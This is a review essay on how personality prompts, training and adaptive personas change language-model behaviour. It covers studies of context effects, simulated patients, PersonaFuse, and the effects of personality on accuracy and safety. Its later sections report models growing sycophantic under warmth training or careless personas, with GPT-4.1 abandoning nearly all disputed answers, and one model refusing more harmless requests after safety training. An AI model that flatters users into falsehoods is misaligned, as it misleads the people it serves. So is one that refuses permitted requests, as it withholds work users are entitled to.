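In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave language-model agents the same personality prompts in four situations. Each prompt set one Big Five trait high or low, and the other speaker was an agent with no assigned personality. In the ice-breaking task, the prompted agent answered three casual questions. In the negotiation, it played a buyer demanding a refund from a seller who wanted a bad review taken down. In the "survival" task, the two agents had to agree on the order in which to rescue five artworks from a museum fire. In the empathy task, the prompted agent replied to someone with a painful problem, such as failing an exam again.

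The assigned traits showed most clearly in ice-breaking. In the other situations, the results depended on the measure. When a classifier judged the text alone, the differences between high and low personas were weaker in both the negotiation and the survival task. When the judge was a language model that had been told the task, the differences were again weaker in the negotiation but among the clearest in the survival task. Word counts hardly varied between situations. Highly agreeable agents scored 10.3 or 10.4 for positive emotion words in all four, and disagreeable ones scored 4.6 or 4.7.

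Personality also affected what the agents did. In the negotiation, highly agreeable buyers eventually gave up more than 40 percent of the refund, while disagreeable or highly neurotic ones gave up less than 10 percent for most of the conversation. In the survival task, extraverted agents reached agreement 80 percent of the time and introverted ones 40 percent. Oddly, highly neurotic agents reached agreement 90 percent of the time, but calm ones only 30 percent. All the agreement rates are multiples of 10 percent, which suggests about ten conversations per setting, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

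Han, Kwon and Gratch conclude that the variation is coherent adjustment to the situation rather than random fluctuation, though they leave open whether it works the way human adaptation does. Their results don't rule out random fluctuation, because they didn't check whether each persona's pattern reappeared in a second set of conversations. The differences in the negotiation may be weak simply because an imaginative buyer and an unimaginative one have much the same things to say in an argument about a refund, which fits trait activation theory.

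### Role and style

Repeated conversations make it possible to estimate how much of the variation is noise. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.2 hold 20 ten-turn conversations for each combination of three settings:

- personality: none specified, or one of the Big Five set high
- role: a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there
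- style: none specified, "as emotional as possible" or "as rational as possible".

This produced 1,080 conversations each in English and Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the agent's personality in each conversation. The table shows how much of the variance in the English ratings each setting accounted for. "Combinations" covers cases where the effect of one setting depended on another. The last column shows the remaining variance, mainly differences between conversations with the same prompt.

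| Rated trait | Personality | Role | Style | Combinations | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% | 21% | 20% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% | 19% | 24% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% | 8% | 24% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% | 8% | 32% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

For most traits, repeating an identical prompt produces much less variation than the settings do together, so inconsistency can't explain most of the differences. Even with no personality in the prompt, the agent came across as more conscientious in the shop and more open in casual chat. An emotional style made it seem more agreeable but less conscientious and less stable. The salesperson role made almost all the personas look alike, except for the neurotic one. Results in Japanese were broadly similar.

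The combinations are the closest thing here to an if-then pattern. For example, an emotional style made the conscientious persona seem less conscientious in casual chat, but not when it played a salesperson or a customer.

The percentages depend heavily on Nagao and colleagues' settings. They compared a high level of each trait with no instruction, rather than with a low level. A model that is agreeable and conscientious by default can't score much higher on those traits, but its neuroticism can rise a lot. In casual chat, the neurotic persona got the highest possible neuroticism rating regardless of its style. Part of the contrast between the rows may therefore reflect GPT-5.2's default persona rather than the traits themselves.

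The style setting may also not count as a situation, because an instruction to be as emotional as possible is closer to a direct order to show a certain personality than to an event such as a complaint. Only AI judges rated the conversations, and a second judge, o3-mini, agreed well with Gemini about neuroticism (a correlation of 0.90) but only moderately about agreeableness (0.50). Still, a developer who checks a persona in casual chat and then deploys it as a salesperson shouldn't assume it will come across the same way.

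### Do models notice the user's state?

Users have states too, and an assistant has to recognize those states to adapt to them. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) introduced Chameleon, a dataset of three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, with each user's posts coming from different forums. One program extracted features from each post by looking up words in dictionaries, and another used GPT-4o to find psychological patterns. GPT-4o then used these features to fill in questionnaires as if it were the post's author, producing scores on 26 dimensions, including the Big Five.

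On average, differences between people accounted for 26 percent of the variance with the dictionary method and 28 percent with the other method. Harry and colleagues attribute the remaining 72 to 74 percent to people's states and conclude that states matter more than traits.

That 74 percent does include measurement error. Their formula is

share between persons = trait variance / (trait variance + state variance + error variance)

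and they estimate the state and error variance together. They call the remainder "occasion specificity", but in latent state-trait theory that term excludes error.

The error could be very large, because the two methods' scores for the same dimension correlated at only 0.06 on average. If both methods measured the same thing equally well and made independent errors, an average of only 6% of the variance in their scores would reflect the author's traits and states combined.

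Harry and colleagues argue that noise would have produced more varied results, whereas the share between persons was nearly the same for all 26 dimensions. With three posts per person, however, noise could produce exactly this. Give every post a random score with a variance of 1. People's three-post averages will still differ by chance, with a variance of 1/3. If nobody corrects for this, the apparent share between persons is

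(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25

The dictionary method's figures ranged from 0.25 to 0.27. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that sampling error inflates their variance between persons, and call the 26 percent an upper bound. If they did not correct for this error, the true figure would be about 2 percent for the dictionary method and 5 percent for the other. They therefore consider their 74 percent conservative, but the extra variance could just as well be error as state.

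They also report that the two methods' profiles of a post correlated at 0.71 across all 26 dimensions. This is weaker support than it seems, because their formula appears to use scores from before they put the dimensions on a common scale. The profiles could therefore agree only because some dimensions get higher scores than others for every post.

The scores do contain some information about context. Allowing for differences between authors, posts in a suicide support forum scored higher on neuroticism than posts in a general forum, and posts about personal finance scored higher on valuing achievement. The headline figure is also plausible for people, although Chameleon isn't good evidence for it. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports that 18 to 33 percent of the variance was between persons in studies that measured Big Five states.

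Harry and colleagues then tested whether models respond to users' states. They grouped the posts into six types, such as "distressed and vulnerable" and "driven and assertive". They then gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B 127 questions, each with a description of one of the six types or with none. Adding a description changed the answers somewhat, but the differences between the six types narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054), and the paper calls the models "state-blind".

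The label goes too far, because the similarity measure compared the meaning of whole answers and might barely detect a change in tone. In the paper's own example, a good professor gives an anxious student and a confident one the same information in a different tone. Many of the questions came from international opinion surveys, where it isn't clear that an anxious user should get a different answer. Since the models saw descriptions rather than messages from one person in different moods, the test also couldn't distinguish a failure to respond to states from a failure to respond to traits.

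The last experiment tested three reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Each scored the same answers with and without a description of the user. When the description was of a distressed user, one model's scores rose by 0.76 standard deviations, while the other two models' scores fell by 1.08 and 1.12. Those two models' scores fell almost as much for a driven user, so they seem to react more to the presence of a description than to distress. GPT-4o wrote the answers without seeing any description, so a lower score may be correct when an answer ignores the user's distress.

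Harry and colleagues hold that a model should adapt its answers to the user, but that a reward model should give an answer the same score whoever the user is. These aims conflict because if the score can't depend on the user, the best-scoring answer to a question is the same for everyone, and training on those scores doesn't reward the model for adapting.

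## How can a system change its personality state during a conversation?

A persona prompt normally stays the same throughout a conversation. If the character seems to change, the change comes from the model, as when GPT-5.2 seemed more conscientious in a shop than in casual chat. A developer who wants a particular change, such as an angry patient who calms down when staff are kind, can build an adaptive persona, in which a program updates the trait levels during use in response to the situation or the user.

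*Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system in enough detail to work through by hand. The team built it for medical education, where trainees need to practise on difficult patients. Ordinary chatbots make poor practice patients because they tend to stay friendly however the user behaves.

### From a message to a new prompt

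The system has two personality dimensions, dominance and warmth, and each has five ordered states, which can be numbered 0 to 4. In the version that the researchers tested on people, four things happen after each user message:

1. A language model called the analyser scores the message from 0 to 10 on each dimension.
2. The program uses the scores to update its estimate of the user's current state.
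3. It uses this estimate to choose the virtual patient's next state on each dimension.
4. It puts a text for each chosen state into the system prompt, and a second language model writes the reply.

The text for the lowest level of warmth instructs the model to answer briefly and distantly, without small talk, while the text for the highest level instructs it to be open, cordial and empathetic. The program handles the two dimensions separately, with five texts for each, so there are 25 possible combinations. A role description with the patient's name and problem stays in the prompt throughout.

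The program is a state machine, which means it is always in one of a fixed set of states and has a rule for moving between them. It outputs ordinary text, so it also works with closed models. Feng and colleagues' PERSONA system instead has a component that predicts which Big Five traits suit the conversation and then steers the model's activations towards them.

### Dominance and warmth instead of the Big Five

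The system that Pielage and colleagues tested used the interpersonal circumplex rather than the Big Five, which they name as a future extension. The circumplex describes how people behave towards each other along two perpendicular dimensions. Dominance (or agency) covers assertiveness and control, and warmth (or communion) covers friendliness and empathy. Someone who kindly takes charge is dominant and warm, while someone who sulks is submissive and cold.

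Psychologists usually regard the circumplex as covering much the same ground as extraversion and agreeableness, but with the axes turned. Extraverted people tend to be both dominant and warm. Agreeable people tend to be warm and not very dominant. This helps explain why some researchers count warmth as a facet of extraversion and others as a facet of agreeableness. If the axes were turned by exactly 45 degrees, the conversion would be

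extraversion = (warmth + dominance) / √2

agreeableness = (warmth − dominance) / √2

The real angle depends on the inventory, so this is only a rough guide. Relative to the middle state, a patient with the highest dominance (+2) and the lowest warmth (−2) has an extraversion of 0 and an agreeableness of −2.8. If the patient calms down to the middle of both scales, agreeableness rises by 2.8 and extraversion does not change. In Big Five terms, a hostile patient who softens mainly becomes more agreeable.

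Openness and conscientiousness have no counterpart in the circumplex, and neuroticism largely falls outside it. Adding them to the software would be easy, since it would only need five sets of states instead of two. It is less clear that the analyser could score them, because a one-line message about an appointment can easily show hostility but rarely shows much about the sender's imagination.

### The transition rule

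For each dimension, the program calculates a probability for each of the five states and draws the next state at random. With the weights that Pielage and colleagues chose for the virtual patient, the rule is

chance of each next state = 0.1 × default pull + 0.5 × current pull + 0.3 × previous probabilities + 0.1 × user's score

Each of the four terms is a set of five probabilities that add up to 1. The default pull favours the state in which the character started, and the current pull favours the state it is in now. Both follow a bell curve, so neighbouring states can get a share too. The user's score puts all its probability on one state. The previous probabilities carry over the influence of earlier messages, and the program updates them after every message with the same formula, leaving out the current pull and doubling the other weights so that they still add up to 1:

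new probabilities = 0.2 × default pull + 0.6 × previous probabilities + 0.2 × user's score

Suppose the character starts at state 0, all the previous probability is at 0, and the user scores 4 on every message. Suppose also that neighbouring states lie one unit apart. The bell curve for the patient has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so each pull then falls almost entirely on a single state. As long as the character is still at 0, its chance of moving to 4 develops like this:

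| Message | Previous probability of state 4 | Chance of moving to state 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.10 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.16 |
| Third | 0.32 | 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.196 |

The character has a 39 percent chance of moving by the third message (1 − 0.90 × 0.84 × 0.804). While it stays at 0, its chance of moving at each message keeps rising but levels off at 25 percent.

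With these weights, the program has to draw the next state at random. At state 0, the pulls toward the default and current states alone give a 60 percent chance of staying, so a program that always picked the most probable state would never leave state 0.

In this example the character also goes straight from the lowest state to the highest. Pielage and colleagues chose bell curves because theories of personality usually assume that people move to a neighbouring state more often than to a distant one, but a curve this narrow gives neighbouring states almost no advantage. They set the standard deviation to 0.6 for tracking the user, so a pull centred on a middle state puts about two thirds of its probability on that state and about a sixth on each neighbour.

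### Where the character ends up

The weights also determine what happens in a very long conversation. If the user's score stays the same and differs from the default, the rule implies that

share of turns in the default state = default weight / (default weight + user weight)

With both weights at 0.1, the share is one half. A user who consistently scored 4 for warmth would get the coldest version of the character in about half of its replies. Raising the user weight to 0.3, and lowering the weight on the previous probabilities by the same amount, would reduce this to a quarter. The other two weights affect how quickly the character changes and how long it stays in a state, but not this long-run share.

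This gives the character something like a trait in Fleeson's sense, a distribution of states.

### How well does the analyser read a message?

The rule is only useful if the scores are roughly right. To check them, Pielage and colleagues had three experts with a background in psychology rate 109 German messages from patients and doctors, and used the median rating as the correct answer. The experts agreed only moderately, with coefficients of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement.

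The table compares five analysers. Two are versions of a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, which the researchers trained on sentences that GPT-4.1 wrote to illustrate each level of dominance and warmth. "Near" means within one point of the experts' rating, and the average error is in points.

| Analyser | Dominance: exact / near | Average error | Warmth: exact / near | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
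| GPT-4.1 mini | 7% / 27% | 2.6 | 29% / 73% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% / 25% | 2.8 | 32% / 69% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, short prompt | 30% / 73% | 1.1 | 20% / 42% | 2.0 |
| Small Qwen, fine-tuned to write a score | 26% / 62% | 1.6 | 7% / 23% | 2.8 |
| Small Qwen, new output layer | 23% / 51% | 2.2 | 16% / 42% | 2.1 |

The user study used the analyser in the first row, which rated warmth fairly well but whose dominance scores were almost useless. Random guessing on an 11-point scale would be exactly right 9 percent of the time, and always answering 5 would give an average error of 2.7 if the experts' ratings were evenly spread.

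Pielage and colleagues' claim that small fine-tuned classifiers are about as precise as large models holds for dominance, where most of the large models were poor, but not for warmth. Part of the problem is that GPT-4.1, which wrote the training data, tended to produce sentences that clearly show a trait, while real chats are full of messages like "Okay" that show almost nothing.

A wrong score does less harm than these figures suggest, because the program smooths scores over several messages and the patient has only five states. But smoothing only reduces random errors, so it won't help if the analyser consistently reads polite German requests as too dominant.

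### Forty people and an angry patient

In the user study, 40 people chatted in German with Herr Schneider, a simulated patient whose messages GPT-4.1 wrote. His clinic appointment had been postponed several times, and he started out dominant and uncooperative. Pielage and colleagues were looking for complementarity, a pattern from research on human conversations in which people tend to respond to warmth with warmth but to dominance with submission.

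Users were friendly to Herr Schneider, and he gradually became warmer. The pattern for dominance was less clear. Users were rather submissive at first and then mostly stayed in the middle of the scale, while his dominance fell over time. In conversations of more than 15 turns, some users grew more forceful as one proposed appointment after another fell through. He should then have backed down, but he sometimes returned to his dominant default. The researchers attributed this to the randomness of the transitions, and the constant pull toward the default makes such returns likely.

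Some participants said afterwards that the simulated patient had annoyed them as a real person would, which is encouraging for a training tool. The rest of the evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers describe no comparison group with a patient that didn't adapt.

They programmed the complementarity, so the user's estimated warmth pulls the patient's warmth in the same direction, and the user's estimated dominance pulls his dominance in the opposite direction. If the patient follows this pattern, we learn that the software works, but nothing new about conversation. The users' reactions to him are a finding about people, though without a comparison group we can't tell how much they were due to his changing personality.

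Some of the patient's warming is built in, whatever the user does. He starts near one end of the scale, while the program starts its estimate of the user in the middle and keeps pulling it back there. Suppose his default warmth is 0. By my arithmetic, his long-run average would be 1.0 with a neutral user, who scores 2 on every message, about 1.7 with a user who always scores 4, and about 0.3 with one who always scores 0.

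The role description also tells the model to cooperate once the clinic makes a usable offer, and suggests phrases such as "Thank you for your effort". GPT-4.1 would probably have followed that instruction without the state machine. The published curves show the program's own states, and the researchers don't report independent ratings of whether his messages read as warmer.

A better test would give some participants a patient with a fixed hostile prompt and others a patient with only the role description. A third group could get a patient whose personality states are taken from someone else's conversation, so that he changes just as much but not in response to the participant. If participants learned more from the responsive patient than from this one, the adaptation itself would explain the difference. The study didn't measure learning, so we also don't know whether practising on Herr Schneider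 makes anyone better at calming real patients.

### PersonaFuse: adapting to the task

Herr Schneider adapts to the user's current behavior. The model in *PersonaFuse* (Tang, Yang and Abbasi, 2025) adapts to what a request calls for, such as a calm, organized answer for a worried employee or an imaginative one in a brainstorming session. *PersonaFuse* takes this idea from trait activation theory.

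PersonaFuse adds ten adapters to Llama 3.1 8B. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, and here there is one for the high end and one for the low end of each Big Five trait. A small network called a router turns the user's request into a vector and compares it with a vector for each adapter. The closer the match, the more that adapter contributes:

weight of an adapter = e^(its cosine) / sum of e^(cosine) over all ten adapters

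This spreads the weight widely across the adapters, including irrelevant ones. Suppose a request matches three of the ten adapters perfectly (a cosine of 1) and is unrelated to the other seven (a cosine of 0). Each of the three gets 18 percent of the weight, and the seven irrelevant ones still get 46 percent between them. No single adapter can get more than 45 percent for any request.

To train the system, Tang and colleagues took about 100,000 requests from public datasets. Another language model, Falcon3 10B, listed the social and task cues in each request, named the traits a good reply should express, and wrote the reply. The researchers then trained the adapters on the replies and the router on the trait labels.

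Some of those labels mix up the user's state with the assistant's. In one training example, a user is nervous about losing pay because of a cancelled shift, and Falcon labels the reply as high in agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism. Elsewhere, Tang and colleagues say an anxious user should get a reply low in neuroticism, which makes more sense. They acknowledge the labels aren't always reliable.

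PersonaFuse scored 60.6 on EQ-Bench, a test of understanding emotions in dialogue, while the same base model scored 35.8 after ordinary fine-tuning on Falcon's direct answers. Most of that gain didn't need the adapters, because the base model scored 57.7 with no extra training when prompted to work through the cues and traits before replying. On EmoBench, a second test of emotional intelligence, PersonaFuse scored 0.40, the fine-tuned model 0.29 and the prompted model 0.39.

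Choosing adapters at random gave only small improvements over ordinary fine-tuning, so the router's choice matters. But Tang and colleagues didn't test a constant mixture, such as the router's average weights applied to every request, so we can't tell whether changing the mixture for each request helps. A generally kind and careful mixture might do just as well. They also tested how good the answers were, but not whether they expressed the intended traits.

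People compared PersonaFuse's replies with those of other models on 20 emotional dialogues. They preferred PersonaFuse's replies to those of the standard instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B 74 percent of the time, and to GPT-4o's 58 percent of the time. With so few dialogues, 58 percent is too close to 50 to show that people prefer PersonaFuse to GPT-4o.

In *Trait Activation in Silicon*, Li, Wu and colleagues apply a similar idea to role-playing. They argue that safety and helpfulness training gives models "personality inertia", so the characters they play stay pleasant even under pressure that should bring out their worse traits. Their system, PD-LLM, is meant to let characters react to their situation.

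### Estimating the user's traits

Neither Herr Schneider nor PersonaFuse infers what the user is usually like. Tang and colleagues list this as a limitation, because two people making the same request may want different styles of reply.

A preprint from August 2026 describes an experimental assistant for mental health support that estimates the user's Big Five traits. After each message, GPT-4 uses the conversation so far to rate each trait as high, low or unclear. A trait stays unclear until the model's confidence is fairly high. The program then adds an instruction for each trait it has identified. An anxious user gets extra comfort, an introverted one a calmer and more reflective tone, and a conscientious one more structure.

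The main test used 20 simulated conversations, half with the adaptive assistant and half with an ordinary supportive one. GPT-4 also played the users, each with traits all at one extreme or all at the other. An AI judge decided that the adaptive assistant met the user's personality needs in all 60 of its replies, and the ordinary assistant in 5 of 60. This gap is less impressive than it sounds because the judge knew the user's profile and looked for replies that fitted it, which is what the program had told the adaptive assistant to write.

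The program identified 83 percent of traits correctly for extreme profiles but only 58 percent for the more realistic mixed profiles. Most of the drop came from traits it marked as unclear, which is a sensible way to fail because the assistant then falls back on its ordinary style. The adaptive version still had an advantage with mixed profiles, though a smaller one, when both assistants replied to identical messages and three other AI models judged the replies. No human users took part, so there is no evidence yet that the assistant helps anyone.

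A more basic difficulty is that the program can't distinguish a trait from a state in one short conversation, and each conversation lasted only six exchanges. Someone who writes to a support service on a bad night will sound neurotic, even if they are calm for the rest of the year. To tell the difference, the program would need to see the same person on several occasions.

### Telling the model the trait, or letting it react

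Even with a perfect estimate of the user's personality, telling the model about it may not be the best way to adapt. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) tested this with simulated users looking for a restaurant or hotel. Each user had one Big Five trait at its high or low end. The assistant was given either no instruction about personality, an instruction to adapt to the personality the user showed in the conversation, or the correct trait with a description of it.

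The experiment covered 9,000 conversations with GPT-4o, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two AI judges compared pairs of conversations and picked the assistant that the user would probably find more satisfying. The table shows each side's percentage of wins, leaving out ties.

| User | Told the trait vs no adaptation | Reacts to behaviour vs no adaptation | Reacts to behaviour vs told the trait |
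|---|---|---|---|
| High openness | 82–17 | 59–39 | 29–69 |
| High extraversion | 73–26 | 60–36 | 40–57 |
| High neuroticism | 64–35 | 68–31 | 59–40 |
| Low extraversion | 38–55 | 62–30 | 68–26 |
| Low agreeableness | 32–68 | 55–44 | 77–23 |
| All ten types | 57–39 | 60–35 | 52–43 |

Overall, both kinds of adaptation worked better than no adaptation. Knowing the user's trait helped the assistant most when the user showed it openly. With introverted users it backfired, perhaps because they gave the assistant so little information. They wrote only seven or eight words per message, and the judges noticed their introversion no more often than chance.

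Results were worst with disagreeable users. When told that the user was disagreeable, Qwen and Gemini became hostile, while GPT-4o did not. The judges rated these assistants much higher for fitting the user's personality but thought the user would be less satisfied.

This problem arises because the label described the user but not how to respond, and two of the models treated it as a style to copy. Pielage and colleagues avoid this for dominance by moving the system's dominance in the opposite direction from the user's, but their rule for warmth copies the user. That suits a patient who is supposed to be difficult, but it would make a customer service agent respond coldly to an angry customer.

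Shoaeinaeini and colleagues conclude that reacting to observable behaviour is more robust than relying on a psychological label. Their results support this for disagreeable and introverted users, but the label worked better for open and extraverted ones. Both forms of adaptation led to slightly more unsupported claims. Their truthfulness ratings were 4.61 and 4.54 out of 5, compared with 4.71 without adaptation.

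Real users may react differently. People judged 175 of the pairs, and they agreed with the AI judges 59 percent of the time and with each other 47 percent of the time. Like the AI judges, they were judging what somebody else would like. The simulated users also kept the same personality throughout, so the experiment can't show how well either approach would follow a change of mood.

### When the three kinds of adaptation conflict

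| Adapts to | Example | How often it should change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| the task | PersonaFuse | with each new request | users with the same request want different things |
| the user's momentary state | the virtual patient | with each message | short messages carry little evidence |
| the user's traits | the mental health assistant | slowly, over many conversations | a passing mood can look like a trait |

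Adapting to the task, the user's current state or the user's long-term traits would often lead to much the same reply, but not always. For example, a student who is normally relaxed and sociable might write in a panic the night before an exam to ask for a revision plan. The task calls for an organized answer, but the student's state calls for reassurance first, and probably a shorter plan. A program relying on traits it had learned over several months might choose a chatty tone, which would be wrong that night.

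In this case the momentary state should probably take priority over the trait, because it is direct evidence of what the student needs now. Traits are more useful when a message gives few clues, such as at the start of a conversation. The transition rule could combine the two by using the task and the user's known traits to set a default state, then letting each new message shift the assistant away from it. None of these studies tests that combination, and it would need a larger user weight than Herr Schneider's, or the assistant would stay breezy for too long.

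## Does changing a model's personality change its accuracy and safety?

Changing a model's personality can affect how accurately it answers questions and how reliably it refuses dangerous requests. The largest declines so far come from prompts that ask for an extreme character. Researchers disagree about how much harm a milder change does, such as a warmer tone.

### A careless character in five models

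In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) gave five models personality prompts and then ran standard tests on them. The prompts used the adjectives from Serapio-García and colleagues, always with the strongest qualifier. The prompt for low conscientiousness describes someone extremely messy, irresponsible, lazy, negligent and careless, among other things.

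The researchers first checked the prompts with the 300-item IPIP-NEO. GPT-4.1 scored 4.05 on conscientiousness with no personality prompt, 5.00 with the high-conscientiousness prompt and 1.10 with the low-conscientiousness prompt. The other models reached similar extremes.

The table shows scores in percent without and with the low-conscientiousness prompt. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on school and university subjects, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. "Everyday morality" is part of the ETHICS test. The last column shows how often the model changed its answer to a factual question after a user disputed it.

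| Model | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Everyday morality | Changed its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.6 → 67.8 | 83.2 → 44.4 | 71.4 → 38.7 | 9.5 → 98.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.8 → 69.8 | 71.5 → 43.3 | 67.0 → 45.2 | 79.2 → 87.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5 → 58.9 | 49.6 → 50.6 | 63.0 → 51.3 | 91.7 → 83.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.0 → 86.3 | 77.2 → 65.0 | 64.9 → 60.1 | 62.5 → 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.4 → 88.3 | 78.1 → 72.9 | 71.5 → 67.0 | 40.5 → 80.7 |

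GPT-4.1 lost 17 points on MMLU and almost half its TruthfulQA score, and it gave up nearly every answer that a user disputed. DeepSeek-V3 lost only one point on MMLU, although its self-rated conscientiousness fell nearly as low as GPT-4.1's (to 1.27). The questionnaire scores therefore did not predict how much the character would affect a model's answers.

Fitz and colleagues write that low conscientiousness lowers models' scores on safety tasks by 20 to 40 points, but this fits only two of the five models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B. They also count a lower score on WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, as a loss of safety, although a model that gets those questions wrong is arguably safer.

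The opposite prompt brought little benefit. Extreme conscientiousness left GPT-4.1's MMLU and TruthfulQA scores almost exactly where they were.

### Disposition or instruction?

An instruction to be lazy and careless is close to an order to answer badly. An actor playing a negligent student would also fill in an exam wrongly, without becoming less diligent. The results for low agreeableness have the same problem, because the adjectives in that prompt include "immoral" and "dishonest". The prompt lowered the everyday morality score by 20 to 32 points in all five models, a more consistent effect than low conscientiousness had.

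Literal instruction-following doesn't explain all of these results. A prompt for extreme extraversion lowered TruthfulQA scores in all five models, by 3 to 9 points, although its adjectives (such as friendly, talkative, bold and cheerful) have nothing to do with truth. A prompt for a middling level of every trait, which presumably includes being neither honest nor dishonest, raised those scores in all five models, by 2 to 12 points, and lowered MMLU scores by less than 2 points. These smaller effects are more interesting than the collapse of GPT-4.1, but each was tested with only one style of prompt.

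For conscientiousness, Fitz and colleagues varied the wording of the prompts, making them academic, poetic or childlike, for example. On average, scores under the high- and low-conscientiousness prompts still differed by about 13 points on TruthfulQA and 4 on MMLU. This rules out an accident of phrasing, but every version of the low prompt is still an instruction to be careless.

Two other control conditions would be more informative. The first would keep the careless character but add an instruction to answer correctly anyway. If the scores recovered, the model had only been playing the role. The second would drop the character and tell the model to answer carelessly. If the scores fell just as far, the personality description had no additional effect.

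A third approach changes the trait without describing it in the prompt. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) turned a feature associated with conscientiousness up or down inside a network. Turning it down lowered the score for teamwork from 0.61 to 0.43, and turning it up raised the score for ethical competence from 0.46 to 0.62. These changes occurred without any instruction to be careless or careful, so they are better evidence for something like a disposition, though the feature could still represent a careful character that the model is portraying.

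In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the weights instead. They trained four models with 3 to 8 billion weights to favour either "Thinking" (logic and consistency) or "Feeling" (personal values and other people), which are categories from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire rather than the Big Five. They then tested the models with no personality prompt.

Training hardly changed accuracy. In 22 of 24 comparisons on science, reading and mathematics tests, scores differed from the original model's by less than 1.2 points. But the models' judgements changed a lot. When Llama 3.2 3B interpreted indirect replies to yes-or-no questions, the original model classified 24 percent of them as unclear, compared with 3 percent for the Thinking version and 72 percent for the Feeling version. Training had therefore created a tendency that appeared without any instruction.

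Liu and colleagues also tested whether an opposing prompt could cancel the tendency. In one task, the model chose between machines with longer or shorter track records. The original Llama 3.2 3B picked the less-tried machine 74 percent of the time and the Feeling version 31 percent, a gap of 43 points. With a Thinking prompt, the original picked it 79 percent of the time and the Feeling version 66 percent, a gap of 12 points. The short prompt removed most of the difference here and reversed it in another of their examples, although the researchers conclude that instructions don't readily override trained tendencies.

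### Personas that help, or do nothing

Many personas are expert roles rather than traits, and their effects depend on the task. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested six models and found that expert roles lowered MMLU accuracy, though shorter role descriptions lowered it less. On a test of open-ended answers, the roles helped with extracting information and science questions but hurt coding. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared 38 expert roles on 1,140 questions and found only small differences overall. The roles helped most with advice in fields such as medicine and psychology, while plain prompts often worked better for explaining concepts.

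Giving a model a persona can also make it less likely to follow the user's other instructions. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports an odds ratio of 0.124 for following a specific constraint, such as a required format. At that ratio, a model that followed 90 percent of constraints without a persona would follow about 53 percent with one. Adjusting for answer length barely changed the ratio, so longer answers don't explain the decline. The decline also appeared in Gemini, Claude and GPT models.

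The situation described in a prompt can affect a model's performance even when the prompt assigns no character. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), most scenarios that shifted GPT-OSS-120b's openness score improved its reasoning, while a large drop in its agreeableness score was associated with worse reading comprehension. Each scenario combined a place and an event, so something other than the shift in personality could have caused these changes.

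Personas can weaken a model's safeguards against harmful requests, but training on traits can also strengthen them. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) did this with just 66 personality statements and almost no loss on general tests. Their main model also became somewhat more cautious, refusing 66 percent of a set of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, compared with 53 percent before.

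### Training models to be warm

Companies often want their assistants to be warm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how warmth affects accuracy and sycophancy. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, then trained five models on the result: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. The rewriting instructions, printed in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to show empathy, reassure the user and validate their feelings while keeping every factual detail the same.

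Warmth here means how far a text leads users to infer good intentions, including friendliness, trustworthiness and sociability. This is close to agreeableness, but sociability belongs to extraversion in the Big Five. Warmth is also measured differently, by using an older language model, GPT-2, to compare how likely a text is after words such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". A model could score high without rating itself as agreeable.

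The original models answered 4 to 35 percent of questions incorrectly, depending on the task. Training them to be warmer raised the error rate by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on disinformation, 8.4 on common falsehoods and 8.6 on medical questions. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's web page about the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), most models reject the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack, but a warmer one might call it "an interesting response".

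The gap between warm and original models grew when the user was sad or mistaken:

| The user's message contains | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| only the question | 7.4 points |
| the question and admiration for the model | 5.2 points |
| the question and sadness | 11.9 points |
| the question and a false belief | 11.0 points |
| the question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

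The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages and presumably describes the worst cases.

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations for the warm models' higher error rate. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and school mathematics, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

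The most important control was training three of the larger models on the same conversations in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the losses. But the cold replies were also direct and concise, which may itself help accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show how training in an ordinary tone would have affected error rates.

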